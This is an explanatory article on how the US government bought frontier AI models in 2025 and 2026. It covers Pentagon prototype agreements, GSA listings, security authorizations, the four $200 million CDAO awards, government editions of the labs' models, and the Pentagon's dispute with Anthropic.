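# US government contracts with frontier AI companies: the 2025 Pentagon and federal deals and what followed

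## How the US government buys AI models

In 2025 the United States government became a direct customer of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the frontier labs that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Officials signed purchase agreements with the labs, whereas well-known scenarios of advanced AI had expected the state to nationalize them or take direct command once their work mattered enough to national security. The purchases may still bind the two sides, though more loosely than a takeover would, because the government has some influence over its suppliers and they gain some over it if it comes to depend on their models. How closely the two sides are bound depends on the type of contract, the money committed, who runs the computers, and whose rules govern the use of the model.

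Two offices did most of the buying. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) buys for the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense. Under a 2025 executive order, the department also goes by the Department of War. Suppliers have adopted that name, including OpenAI in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), which announced a version of ChatGPT for the Pentagon's own AI portal. The procurement statutes use "Department of Defense". In July 2025, CDAO (2025) announced awards to all four labs and said it had made them under its own buying authority.

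Civilian agencies buy AI models through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing arm. GSA says it oversees more than $110 billion in products and services bought through federal contracts. In AI deals, it mainly negotiates the terms on which other agencies can order.

### The other transaction agreement

The Pentagon used other transaction agreements, which are legally binding and take their name from their definition as transactions "other than a contract, grant, or cooperative agreement". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, traces their history in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). In 1989 Congress authorized the Pentagon's agency for breakthrough research to use them, but only for research projects. Congress later extended the authority to the whole department, and then to prototypes and production.

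The legal basis for prototype projects is section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. The statutory term "prototype" includes a business process and "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", so a chatbot already on sale can count as a prototype when the Pentagon tries it on a new task.

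An agreement must also meet one of four conditions:

- a "nontraditional defense contractor" or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- a senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

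A lab new to defense work meets the first condition. The U.S. Code's *Nontraditional defense contractor* section covers any company that, for at least a year before the Pentagon seeks offers, has done no Pentagon work subject to full coverage under the government's cost accounting standards. Companies of any size can qualify, and GAO classes Microsoft as nontraditional even though the Pentagon committed $1.7 billion to it through these agreements in fiscal years 2021 to 2024. A company can sell to the Pentagon for years and keep the status if none of its work falls under the full accounting rules. The Senate proposed another way to qualify, based on how companies allocate research costs, but negotiators removed it from the final defense act for 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Expanded ‘non-traditional’ contractor definition dropped from final NDAA* (2025).

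An other transaction agreement frees the company from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the standard rulebook for government contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists exemptions from rules on solicitation, publication, competition and pricing, and from the cost accounting standards. Ethics and national security requirements still apply, and officials must use competitive procedures as far as practicable. Companies new to government work have told GAO that they dislike the slow awards, the demands on their intellectual property, and the need to build an accounting system that only the government wants. The agreement lets both sides start from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper".

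GAO warns that writing agreements from scratch can weaken accountability and make it harder to see what contractors spend. Losing bidders also have fewer ways to protest. GAO generally hears only the objection that an agency should not have used this type of agreement at all, and the Court of Federal Claims takes cases connected with a later procurement. Agreements worth more than $5 million normally give the head of GAO a right to examine the company's records, but this does not apply to a company that signed no other agreement allowing a government audit in the previous year. The public sees even less. The news site The Intercept had to sue for the records before it could publish details of the four labs' agreements in Biddle (2026), *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

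The Pentagon was already using other transaction agreements widely before it signed any with the labs. Its commitments through them grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to GAO. In March 2025, three months before the first agreement with a lab, the Secretary of Defense told the department to use these agreements by default in its software acquisition program. Ordinary contracts are also becoming more like them, because the defense act for 2026 exempts nontraditional contractors from several cost and pricing rules in ordinary contracts too, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

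### From prototype to production

A prototype agreement can be worth far more to a company than the sum written in it, because it can lead to a production award for which rivals cannot compete. Under subsection (f) of section 4022, the Pentagon may give the participants this follow-on award without a new competition if it chose them competitively for the prototype and they completed it successfully.

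"Successfully completed" is a loose test. *Prototype Other Transactions*, guidance from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains Pentagon buyers, requires the responsible official to state in writing that the work met its key technical goals, satisfied the success measures in the agreement, or produced "a particularly favorable or unexpected result" that justifies production. The official may do this before the project ends, and for only one part of it. For example, a lab whose model proves useful for sorting maintenance reports could win a production award for that task while the rest of its prototype work continues.

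Larger agreements face stricter approval rules. For a prototype expected to cost between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must find in writing that this type of agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, officials must also give Congress 30 days' notice. An agreement planned at $200 million therefore requires the written finding but no advance notice to Congress. A follow-on award above $100 million needs a written finding that it is essential to critical national security objectives, and officials must inform Congress when they make that finding. Section 4022 does not otherwise limit the size of production.

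Production agreements can be large but uncertain. Microsoft won a ten-year agreement worth up to $21.9 billion to produce the Army's augmented-reality headset, but technical problems caused delays and the Army cut the program back. How often prototypes reach production is unknown, and GAO found that the Pentagon does not track how many lead to standard production contracts. Of 18 weapon systems that GAO examined, ten planned to switch to standard contracts for production, partly because officials wanted a better view of costs.

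The headset's $21.9 billion was a ceiling, the most that the government may pay under an agreement. A ceiling doesn't commit the government to spend anything, so it is better evidence of what officials might want to buy than of what they have bought. An obligation is money that the government has legally committed to pay, and it can be far less than the ceiling. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a public record of OpenAI's June 2025 agreement, reproduces a Pentagon notice that lists a value of $200,000,000 and an obligation at signing of $1,999,998, about one percent of that value.

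### The GSA schedule

GSA's Federal Supply Schedule, also called the Multiple Award Schedule, works like a catalogue. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *8.402 General* describes the process. GSA and a supplier sign a contract that fixes prices for a set period but leaves the quantity open. The supplier publishes a price list, with the terms and conditions for each item. Any eligible agency can then order directly from the supplier, through an online shop or by asking for quotes, and can pay by government charge card.

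On August 5, 2025, GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the schedule. Agencies ordinarily spend months negotiating their own terms for products that are not listed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). Later that month, a GSA memo (2025) shortened the ordering procedure, keeping "only the essential requirements".

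A listing on the GSA schedule makes a model easy to buy but guarantees very little revenue, because agencies pay only when they place orders. The schedule is for commercial products, bought much as other customers buy them, while the Pentagon's prototype agreements pay companies to adapt their technology to the buyer's problems. For its listings, GSA announced that it was looking for models with "freedom from ideological bias", in line with the administration's rules for AI purchases.

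GSA also negotiates single government-wide offers with technology companies through OneGov, a program it began in 2025. The day after the August listing, GSA and OpenAI agreed on a price of $1 per agency for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, as reported in Government Executive's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year*. The other labs offered similar prices.

### Permission to handle government data

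Even with a contract or a listing in place, an agency cannot put its data into a model until the cloud service has FedRAMP, the federal security authorization. A 2014 memo, quoted in Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, made FedRAMP the minimum for all Defense Department cloud services, and the department adds its own controls depending on how sensitive the data is.

The Pentagon grades that sensitivity in Impact Levels. Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified data, including data from national security systems, and Level 6 covers secret data. The Defense Information Systems Agency, the Pentagon's network agency, assesses each service and grants the authorization, which can be quite specific. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, for example, ties Level 5 work to particular products and support plans.

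These rules favor companies that already have a cleared cloud or a partner with one. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* reports that Anthropic reached national security agencies by running its Claude Gov models on Amazon's infrastructure and working with the software company Palantir on classified networks. The rules also make it slower to change suppliers, because a replacement model has to run on a system cleared for the same data.

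### Why the supplier keeps a say

An air force that owns a fighter can fly it even on missions the manufacturer opposes. The manufacturer's remaining leverage is over maintenance. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope's legal analysis of the Pentagon's rights in AI systems, cites a 2006 GAO report on aircraft such as the C-17 and F-22, where the military's lack of rights to technical data limited its plans to maintain them.

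When a lab sells the Pentagon a model as a service, the model runs on servers operated by the lab or a cloud partner, and Pentagon staff send it requests over a network. The lab decides when a new version replaces the old one and shapes, through training, which requests the model will refuse. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI.

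The AI company can also attach conditions. Each company has a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with its models, and Anthropic presented its strict policy as a reason to trust Claude with sensitive government work. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in February 2026 that the government would let the company build its own "safety stack", a layered system of safeguards. Because an other transaction agreement does not start from standard contract terms, the parties can negotiate such conditions line by line.

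Trope points out that ordinary defense contracts contain a clause requiring the company to keep working while a dispute is pending. Other transaction agreements are not covered by the regulation that requires this clause, so a lab has the same obligation only if the negotiators include a similar term. Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program to identify objects in drone footage, suggests why this matters. More than 3,000 employees asked the company to cancel the work. Google continued, probably without any right to cancel, and then chose not to seek the follow-on contracts.

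It is harder to judge how much influence a supplier keeps over how its model is used on a classified network, where a cloud company or the government may run the servers and the lab may see none of the traffic. The Pentagon also wants licenses to modify and upgrade AI systems with or without the original contractor, and in August 2025 it published a guide to negotiating them. But a license to modify a frontier model is of limited use without the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and people who can retrain it.

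The government can counter a vendor's leverage by taking its business elsewhere. By September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. That same month a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to shut the company out of military contracts, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

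### The deals by date

The labs began packaging models for government before the Pentagon signed its first agreement with any of them in 2025. R&D World dates ChatGPT Gov to January of that year and Claude Gov to June. xAI's Grok for Government followed in July, alongside plans for custom national security models that Fortune (2025) described. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for the Pentagon's portal in February 2026, but it arrived there more than six months later, together with Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

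| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI announces ChatGPT Gov for US agencies | R&D World |
| June 2025 | Anthropic introduces Claude Gov for classified work | R&D World |
| June 16, 2025 | OpenAI's Pentagon prototype agreement begins, with a $200 million ceiling | HigherGov |
| July 14, 2025 | CDAO announces awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI with the same ceiling | CDAO |
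| July 14, 2025 | xAI presents Grok for Government | Fortune |
| August 5, 2025 | GSA adds Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its schedule | GSA |
| August 6, 2025 | OpenAI offers agencies ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each for a year | Government Executive |
| December 2025 | The Pentagon opens its AI portal, GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini | Vincent |
| February 9, 2026 | OpenAI announces ChatGPT for GenAI.mil | OpenAI |
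| February 27, 2026 | OpenAI reaches a new Pentagon agreement; the government appears to cancel Anthropic's contracts | Fortune |
| Late March 2026 | A district court temporarily blocks the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic | Trope |
| August 31, 2026 | ChatGPT and Grok join Gemini on GenAI.mil | Vincent |
| September 11, 2026 | Pentagon officials describe plans to move classified AI work off Anthropic by October | Vincent |
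| September 25, 2026 | An appeals court upholds Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts | Reuters |

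## The four Pentagon prototype agreements of 2025

CDAO made the first of its four agreements, with OpenAI, on June 16, 2025, and announced the other three on July 14. Each has a ceiling of $200 million. The Pentagon published them in its daily lists of contract awards. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), OpenAI Public Sector LLC was to "develop prototype frontier AI capabilities" for national security problems in "both warfighting and enterprise domains". "Enterprise" here means the department's office work, such as purchasing, personnel and health care. Most of the work was to be done in the Washington area, with an estimated completion date of July 2026.

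The three July notices, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), repeat this description almost word for word and add the same editing slip ("in across warfighting and enterprise domains"). The officials evidently worked from one template, so the notices don't show whether the Pentagon wanted anything from Google that it did not also want from Anthropic.

### The company called AIQ Phase

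The July notices list Anthropic PBC, Google Public Sector LLC and a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC. They do not mention xAI, although CDAO named it that day as one of the four winners. AIQ Phase can be linked to xAI by elimination, because CDAO announced four labs, the Pentagon published four agreements with consecutive numbers, and the other three agreements clearly belong to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

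AIQ Phase's relationship to xAI remains unexplained. It could be a subsidiary or a separate company that holds the agreement on xAI's behalf. The public contract record, HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*, has the title "Frontier AI AIQ Prototype" and a San Francisco address, but no reference to xAI or its chatbot, Grok. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Three companies to develop artificial intelligence (AI) for military command and control* also used the name AIQ Phase, listing it beside Anthropic and Google. A search for xAI in the contract data could easily miss xAI's largest Pentagon award of 2025.

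### Agents for military and office work

CDAO wanted the labs to build "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". An agentic workflow is a chain of tasks that an AI system carries out largely by itself, using other software. For example, a chatbot might summarize a file about a late shipment of spare parts, while an agent could also check the supplier's delivery record, draft a complaint and send it to an officer for approval.

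The Pentagon already had chatbots. When it announced the awards, CDAO listed several ways staff could use commercial language models, including an Army workspace open to the combatant commands and the Joint Staff, and data platforms such as the Maven Smart System. A CDAO official told the trade publication Breaking Defense that the OpenAI agreement would go beyond these (*‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*).

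CDAO did not specify the mission areas. It had previously aimed to use AI both for business processes like those of any large corporation and for purely military functions, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*. The military had already tried agents on staff work. It severely restricted, but did not completely ban, projects that would let software use lethal force without human authorization.

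Many people in the department also doubted the underlying technology. A Pentagon task force studied generative AI for almost 18 months before endorsing it, with safeguards, in December 2024. Breaking Defense recalled that the Marine Corps had told its personnel that fall to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". That advice is harder to follow with an agent, because it may act on a wrong output before anyone checks it.

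### What the labs said they would do

The companies' announcements differ more than the notices do. OpenAI (2025) described mainly administrative work: improving how service members and their families get health care, making it easier to examine program and purchasing data, and supporting cyber defense. It added that every use must be consistent with its usage policies. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that those policies ruled out using its models to develop or use weapons.

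That restriction is hard to reconcile with the word "warfighting" in the notice. The two can be compatible, since much of an army's wartime work is logistics, planning and reading reports. But a model that helps planners rank possible targets would be a borderline case, and neither the notice nor OpenAI's announcement makes clear whether the restriction would prohibit it.

Anthropic promised working prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning models given extra training on the Pentagon's own data. It also planned to help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI, and to exchange performance data and operational feedback with the department.

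Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the Pentagon in March 2026, describes the same agreement more modestly. According to the complaint, the company committed to scope and develop possible uses and "eventually" to design a prototype service for the department. Anthropic said it had worked diligently on the scoping and that officials had told it Claude was the best solution for some of the proposals. Because the lawsuit gave Anthropic a strong reason to show how useful it had been, its description of scoping work but no finished prototype suggests that the project was still at an early stage when the two sides fell out.

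A successful prototype could bring Google orders for computing as well as for its Gemini models. Kelly (2025), who runs Google's federal sales, wrote in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* that the Pentagon "may deploy" the company's specialized AI chips, its Agentspace software for building agents, and its data centers across the contiguous United States. He added that an isolated version of Google's cloud had recently received authorization for secret data at Impact Level 6.

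xAI's Grok for Government, launched the same day, covered Grok 4 and a search tool as well as the custom national security models, according to MediaPost's *xAI Announces Grok Chatbot Products For US Government*. Any federal agency could buy the products through GSA, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* reported. These accounts describe what xAI had for sale, and they contain almost nothing about what it would build for CDAO.

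### About one percent of the advertised money

Each of the four agreements had a ceiling of $200 million, which led to headlines about $800 million. At signing, the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 under OpenAI's agreement and under each of the July agreements, or $7,999,992 in total. Breaking Defense pointed out that the full $800 million would follow only if CDAO exercised every option in all four agreements. The term "fixed amount" in the notices refers to the method of payment, in which the government pays agreed sums instead of reimbursing the company's costs.

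| Lab | Company named in the notice | Agreement | Total obligated | End date in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | $1,999,999 (March 2026) | June 15, 2027 |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0013 | $1,999,998 (October 2025) | July 14, 2027 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | $1,999,998 (October 2025) | July 14, 2027 |
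| xAI (by elimination) | AIQ Phase LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | $1,999,998 (October 2025) | July 14, 2027 |

A small first obligation is not unusual. On the day of the July awards, the Air Force obligated $15,000 under a $464 million contract to run and maintain an Oklahoma base, because it expected to order the work as the need arose. By contrast, the June list includes a $28.3 million Navy order for a repair vessel. The Navy knew exactly what it was buying and obligated the full price at once. CDAO was paying the labs to help it find out what to buy, so its later obligations are a better guide to its interest than the first one.

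For OpenAI, those later obligations came to one dollar. HigherGov's record of the agreement, last changed on March 31, 2026, shows a total of $1,999,999 and an end date that officials moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The extra dollar looks like bookkeeping to register the extension. The record also lists $1,999,999 as the agreement's maximum value, and the $200 million appears only in the text of the original notice.

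Breaking Defense initially contrasted OpenAI's award with the Pentagon's usual large technology contracts, which advertise huge sums, spread them over many years and guarantee only a small part. It drew the contrast because OpenAI's work was due to be completed in about a year. More than nine months after signing, the Pentagon had extended the timetable and had still committed only one percent of the ceiling.

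The figures for the other three labs are older, dating from October 2025. The records for Anthropic (HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*), Google (HigherGov's *HQ08832590013*) and AIQ Phase then had identical sums and dates, with nothing added since signing. Any money the Pentagon has committed to them since October would raise the $8 million total.

The records and the notices also differ on when the July agreements end. The notices give an estimated completion date of July 2026, while the records give an end date of July 2027. Anthropic announced a two-year agreement, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described it the same way. The earlier date may apply only to the first funded phase.

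#### Money that these records miss

If a prototype succeeds, the production money will normally appear under a separate award with its own number. In an example from the June list, the Navy gave the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton a contract worth up to $96 million to install and maintain wireless networks for its civilian mariners. The Navy awarded it without competition because the work followed a prototype made under an other transaction agreement, and obligated $30.4 million immediately. A similar award to one of the labs would be much stronger evidence of demand than any of the four ceilings. The public records classify all four agreements as competed, which on paper meets one condition for such an award.

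The Pentagon can also pay the labs through unrelated agreements. In October 2025, US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks, signed a one-year agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training". HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists $3.5 million for it, all of it obligated. That is nearly twice the amount committed to OpenAI under the agreement with the $200 million ceiling.

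Sales through other companies are even harder to trace. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers, through partner platforms since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defense contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the government. In these cases the Pentagon pays the contractor or cloud company, so the lab's share does not appear as an award to the lab. The four agreements can therefore show little activity even when the military uses the same companies' models heavily.

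#### How much the money matters

OpenAI claimed annual recurring revenue of $10 billion in June 2025. At that rate, it would take in the full $200 million in about a week, and the sum the Pentagon actually obligated in less than two hours. Investors had put $40 billion into the company that March. The Pentagon's budget was roughly $1 trillion a year, so even $800 million would be less than 0.1% of it, and $8 million less than 0.001%. The department's budget request sought billions for AI and autonomous systems, including uncrewed "wingman" aircraft, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025).

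The agreements were too small to make either side financially dependent on the other. Losing its award would have had a negligible effect on OpenAI's finances. If the agreements tied the labs to the state, they did so through access, working relationships and the prospect of larger contracts.

### xAI's late addition

Three of the four companies had been under consideration for months when xAI joined them. A former Pentagon contracting official said xAI's contract "came out of nowhere", according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok* (2025). The Pentagon had not considered xAI for such contracts before March 2025, according to *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025), a press extract her office published the same day.

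The timing of xAI's award attracted attention for two reasons. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had until recently led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting effort. Mathews (2025) contrasted that role with the company's new contract in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*. Less than a week before the award, news outlets were also reporting that Grok had posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler".

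On September 10, 2025, Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. She asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, and whether DOGE had reviewed it. She also asked what xAI had agreed to do, how the Pentagon planned to use Grok, and who would be accountable for failures. Hegseth had until September 24 to reply.

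Warren was also concerned about how Musk might use data. He had had access to sensitive contracting, personnel and national security information during his government service, and she saw no sign that the contract limited what he could do with data about national security or his competitors. Her concern about missing limits was speculative, because she did not have the text of the agreement. She also warned that the Pentagon might later find it difficult to switch suppliers.

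The Pentagon gave no public answer at the time. In DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI*, a spokesperson asked about the letter said only that the department replies directly to members of Congress who write to it. In March 2026, Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth about a later agreement to use Grok on classified systems and again raised doubts about how xAI had been included. This suggests that she had not received a private reply that satisfied her.

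The claim that xAI arrived late comes largely from one former official. It is plausible, but a late arrival does not prove favoritism. The Pentagon had an ordinary reason to want a fourth supplier, since xAI trains frontier models and more competitors give a buyer more choice. In June, a CDAO official told Breaking Defense that partnerships with other frontier companies would follow within weeks, so the July round was already in preparation, though the official did not name the companies. Musk had also fallen out with President Trump before the award, which makes presidential favor a less convincing explanation.

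Warren's letter, however, cited analysts who thought xAI lacked the reputation or track record that usually leads to such government contracts. The public record cannot settle the matter. It lists AIQ Phase's agreement as the result of full and open competition but gives the number of bidders as "Not Applicable". The evaluations officials wrote when they chose the four companies would be much more informative.

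### What each side gained besides money

CDAO said the agreements would give the Pentagon experience with frontier AI and make the companies better able to "understand and address critical national security needs". That understanding has commercial value for a lab, because engineers who spend a year learning how the department buys parts or processes intelligence reports can design a product for it with less guesswork than a rival without that access. Anthropic's plan to fine-tune prototypes on Pentagon data would have involved it more deeply in the department's work than selling a standard chatbot could.

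The awards also gave the labs a direct relationship with the department. Anthropic had supplied defense users through partners since 2024, and its complaint describes the July agreement as its first with CDAO. According to the court, the company had already gone through an 18-month vetting process for a Top Secret facility clearance and, in June 2025, received authorization for Pentagon data up to Impact Level 5. OpenAI made the Pentagon pilot the first partnership of a new initiative, OpenAI for Government, which also covered its existing work with NASA, the Treasury and the national laboratories.

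For about $2 million each, the Pentagon got access to the staff of four competing labs and a chance to compare their proposals. It could also learn about new models early, since OpenAI for Government offers customers "insight into what's coming next" to help them plan. The deals mattered to CDAO itself, which had important posts unfilled after the change of administration and faced rumors that the Pentagon might cut it or merge it with other offices. Breaking Defense judged that managing the OpenAI award would help the office but would not guarantee its survival.

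The labs' usage rules still applied at this stage. OpenAI said in its announcement that its own rules remained in force. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon some uses that it denied to ordinary customers, such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's policy for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Pentagon officials granted Anthropic its security clearance with those limits in place, and the court found that they had not treated them as a security risk.

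The court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model. Its influence over military use depended on the department's willingness to keep to the terms and on Anthropic's freedom to refuse new ones. Both came under strain in the fall of 2025, when negotiations over a separate agreement for GenAI.mil led to the dispute that ended with Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts.

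### How little of the text is public

Outsiders have had to reconstruct the agreements from short notices, database entries, company announcements and court papers. In September 2025, two months after the July awards, DefenseScoop reported that no contracting records for the deals had appeared online, apparently meaning records more detailed than the daily notices. It also reported that the Pentagon had not acknowledged any work awarded under the agreements. The HigherGov entries for the July agreements are dated August, so the underlying data probably became public some time after officials entered it.

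Much of the rest of what the public knows about the labs' commitments came from two lawsuits. The Intercept sued for the records, and court filings in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon included an account of the company's own agreement.

Members of Congress have also had trouble getting contract text. In her March 2026 letter, Warren asked for a copy of xAI's agreement on classified systems. That July, Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth that, despite earlier requests, the department had disclosed only that its newer classified-network contracts permitted "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text of the agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI's new parent, SpaceX, and for any changes the parties had proposed during negotiations.

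The notices for the 2025 prototypes do not list the milestones that release further money, the rights to a model trained on Pentagon data, or the measures of success. These terms would matter most if the prototypes led to larger work. A production award can depend on the measures of success, and an outsider who has only the notice cannot check whether a company met them.

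## Versions of the models made for government

All four labs sell products branded as made for government, but how these differ from the commercial versions varies. Some run on separate computers that officials have cleared for sensitive data. Some contain a model that behaves differently from the public one, and some come with permission for uses that the lab's ordinary policy forbids. At its launch, ChatGPT Gov differed only in where the software ran, while Claude Gov differed in hosting, model behavior and permitted uses.

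| Product | Launch | Intended users | Where it runs | Highest data level at first | Highest data level later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Gov, then OpenAI for Government | January 28 and June 16, 2025 | Federal, state and local agencies | The agency's own Microsoft cloud; later also OpenAI's service and Amazon's government cloud | Depended on the agency's own approval | Level 5 |
| Claude Gov | In use by March 2025, announced June 5, 2025 | National security agencies | Amazon's infrastructure and partners' platforms | Top Secret | Top Secret, but the Pentagon was removing it in 2026 |
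| Gemini for Government | August 2025 | Public agencies | Google's cloud | FedRAMP High | Level 5, on GenAI.mil |
| Grok for Government | July 14, 2025 | Federal, state, local and national security customers | Not specified at launch; later GenAI.mil | None announced | Level 5, on GenAI.mil |

The last column leaves out the separate agreements for classified networks that OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent company reached in 2026.

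### OpenAI, Google and xAI

Agencies could install ChatGPT Gov in their own Microsoft Azure cloud, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025). OpenAI supplied the chat interface, and Microsoft's service provided access to the model, then GPT-4o. Staff could upload files, share conversations and build custom chatbots, much as in ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for businesses.

This arrangement left security approval to the agency. OpenAI said self-hosting would make it easier to manage standards such as Impact Level 5 and FedRAMP High, but the product had neither authorization. FedRAMP grades cloud services Low, Moderate or High, according to how much harm a breach could do. OpenAI was still "evaluating" a move to Microsoft's classified cloud regions. Government staff already used its ordinary products, though lightly. Since 2024, more than 90,000 users at federal, state and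 local agencies had sent over 18 million messages, or about 200 each.

In June 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government, which mostly grouped existing products and partnerships under one name. OpenAI also offered custom models for national security "on a limited basis", but did not describe how they would differ from its standard models.

In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its own FedRAMP authorization, at the Moderate level, for a version of ChatGPT Enterprise that it runs itself. OpenAI used FedRAMP 20x, a faster process that relies more on automated checks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, agencies get the company's latest family of models but fewer features. For example, web search uses stored copies of pages instead of the live internet. OpenAI doesn't train its models on these customers' data.

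For more sensitive work, OpenAI offers its coding tool, Codex, and direct access to its models through Amazon's government cloud, at FedRAMP High and Level 5. On the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal, ChatGPT Mil and a version of Grok also handle Level 5 data, Fortune (2026) reported.

Google had an easier path because it owns both the model and the cloud. In *Gemini for Government*, Google sales executive Mitchell (2026) described the product as a "front door" to Google's accredited commercial cloud, its Gemini models and its tools for building agents. He said it included security features authorized at FedRAMP High, and he named CDAO and the Food and Drug Administration among the agencies using Google's AI. He did not mention any change to how Gemini itself behaves. Google's isolated cloud is authorized at the secret level, but that authorization does not automatically cover every product it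 might run.

Grok for Government began as a set of commercial products. xAI (2025) also promised custom models and help from engineers with security clearances, and said its models would "soon" be available in classified environments. The company has since renamed the suite xAI for Government.

xAI did not announce any security authorization at the launch. That September, GSA (2025) described an "upgrade path" from xAI's basic offer to Grok subscriptions "aligned" with FedRAMP and the Pentagon's Impact Levels. The basic offer therefore probably lacked those protections, and a product can be aligned with a standard before anyone has authorized it. Grok reached GenAI.mil almost a year later.

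### How Anthropic reached classified networks

Anthropic got its models onto classified networks by using other companies' clearances. In June 2024, it made Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet available through Amazon's marketplace for the US intelligence community and through Amazon's government cloud, so agencies that already bought computing from Amazon could get Claude from the same supplier.

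The military and intelligence agencies already used Palantir's data analysis software. On November 7, 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that Claude was available inside Palantir's AI platform, in an environment accredited for secret data at Impact Level 6. According to the companies' press release, reproduced by TechPowerUp (2024), Palantir and Amazon were among the few companies that held this accreditation.

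An analyst could now work on secret files in Palantir's software and ask Claude to look for patterns in them, without sending the files to Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) listed processing large amounts of data and speeding up document review among the expected uses. Anthropic did not have to build its own classified cloud.

The Pentagon was already using Claude Gov about three months before its public launch, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases AI models exclusive to US national security customers* (2025) dates to June 5. According to a person familiar with the product cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), it could operate in top secret environments. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*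 (2026) that Claude Gov could analyze documents marked "Top Secret".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on the government's classified networks and the first to provide custom models for national security customers. Scientific American supports the claim about networks, with the qualification "by public accounts", and reported in early 2026 that the other three labs' tools were not yet running on the military's classified networks.

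However, Microsoft said in May 2024 that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud built for US intelligence agencies. Anthropic's claim is easier to defend if it means that no other frontier lab had deployed its own models this way. The starting date is also uncertain. Anthropic says it has supported American forces since June 2024, while the court dates defense and intelligence use to November. The earlier date matches the Amazon listing, but a listing doesn't show that anyone in the military was using the model.

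Anthropic also had less control over Claude when it ran on someone else's classified system. The company's head of public sector testified that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the model once contractors had installed it on a classified cloud cut off from outside networks. Pentagon officials argued in March 2026 that Anthropic could use its continuing updates to sabotage the product, but the government's lawyer told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that he knew of no way for the company to make an update without the Pentagon's consent. The Pentagon could keep using the version it had, but depended on Anthropic for improved ones.

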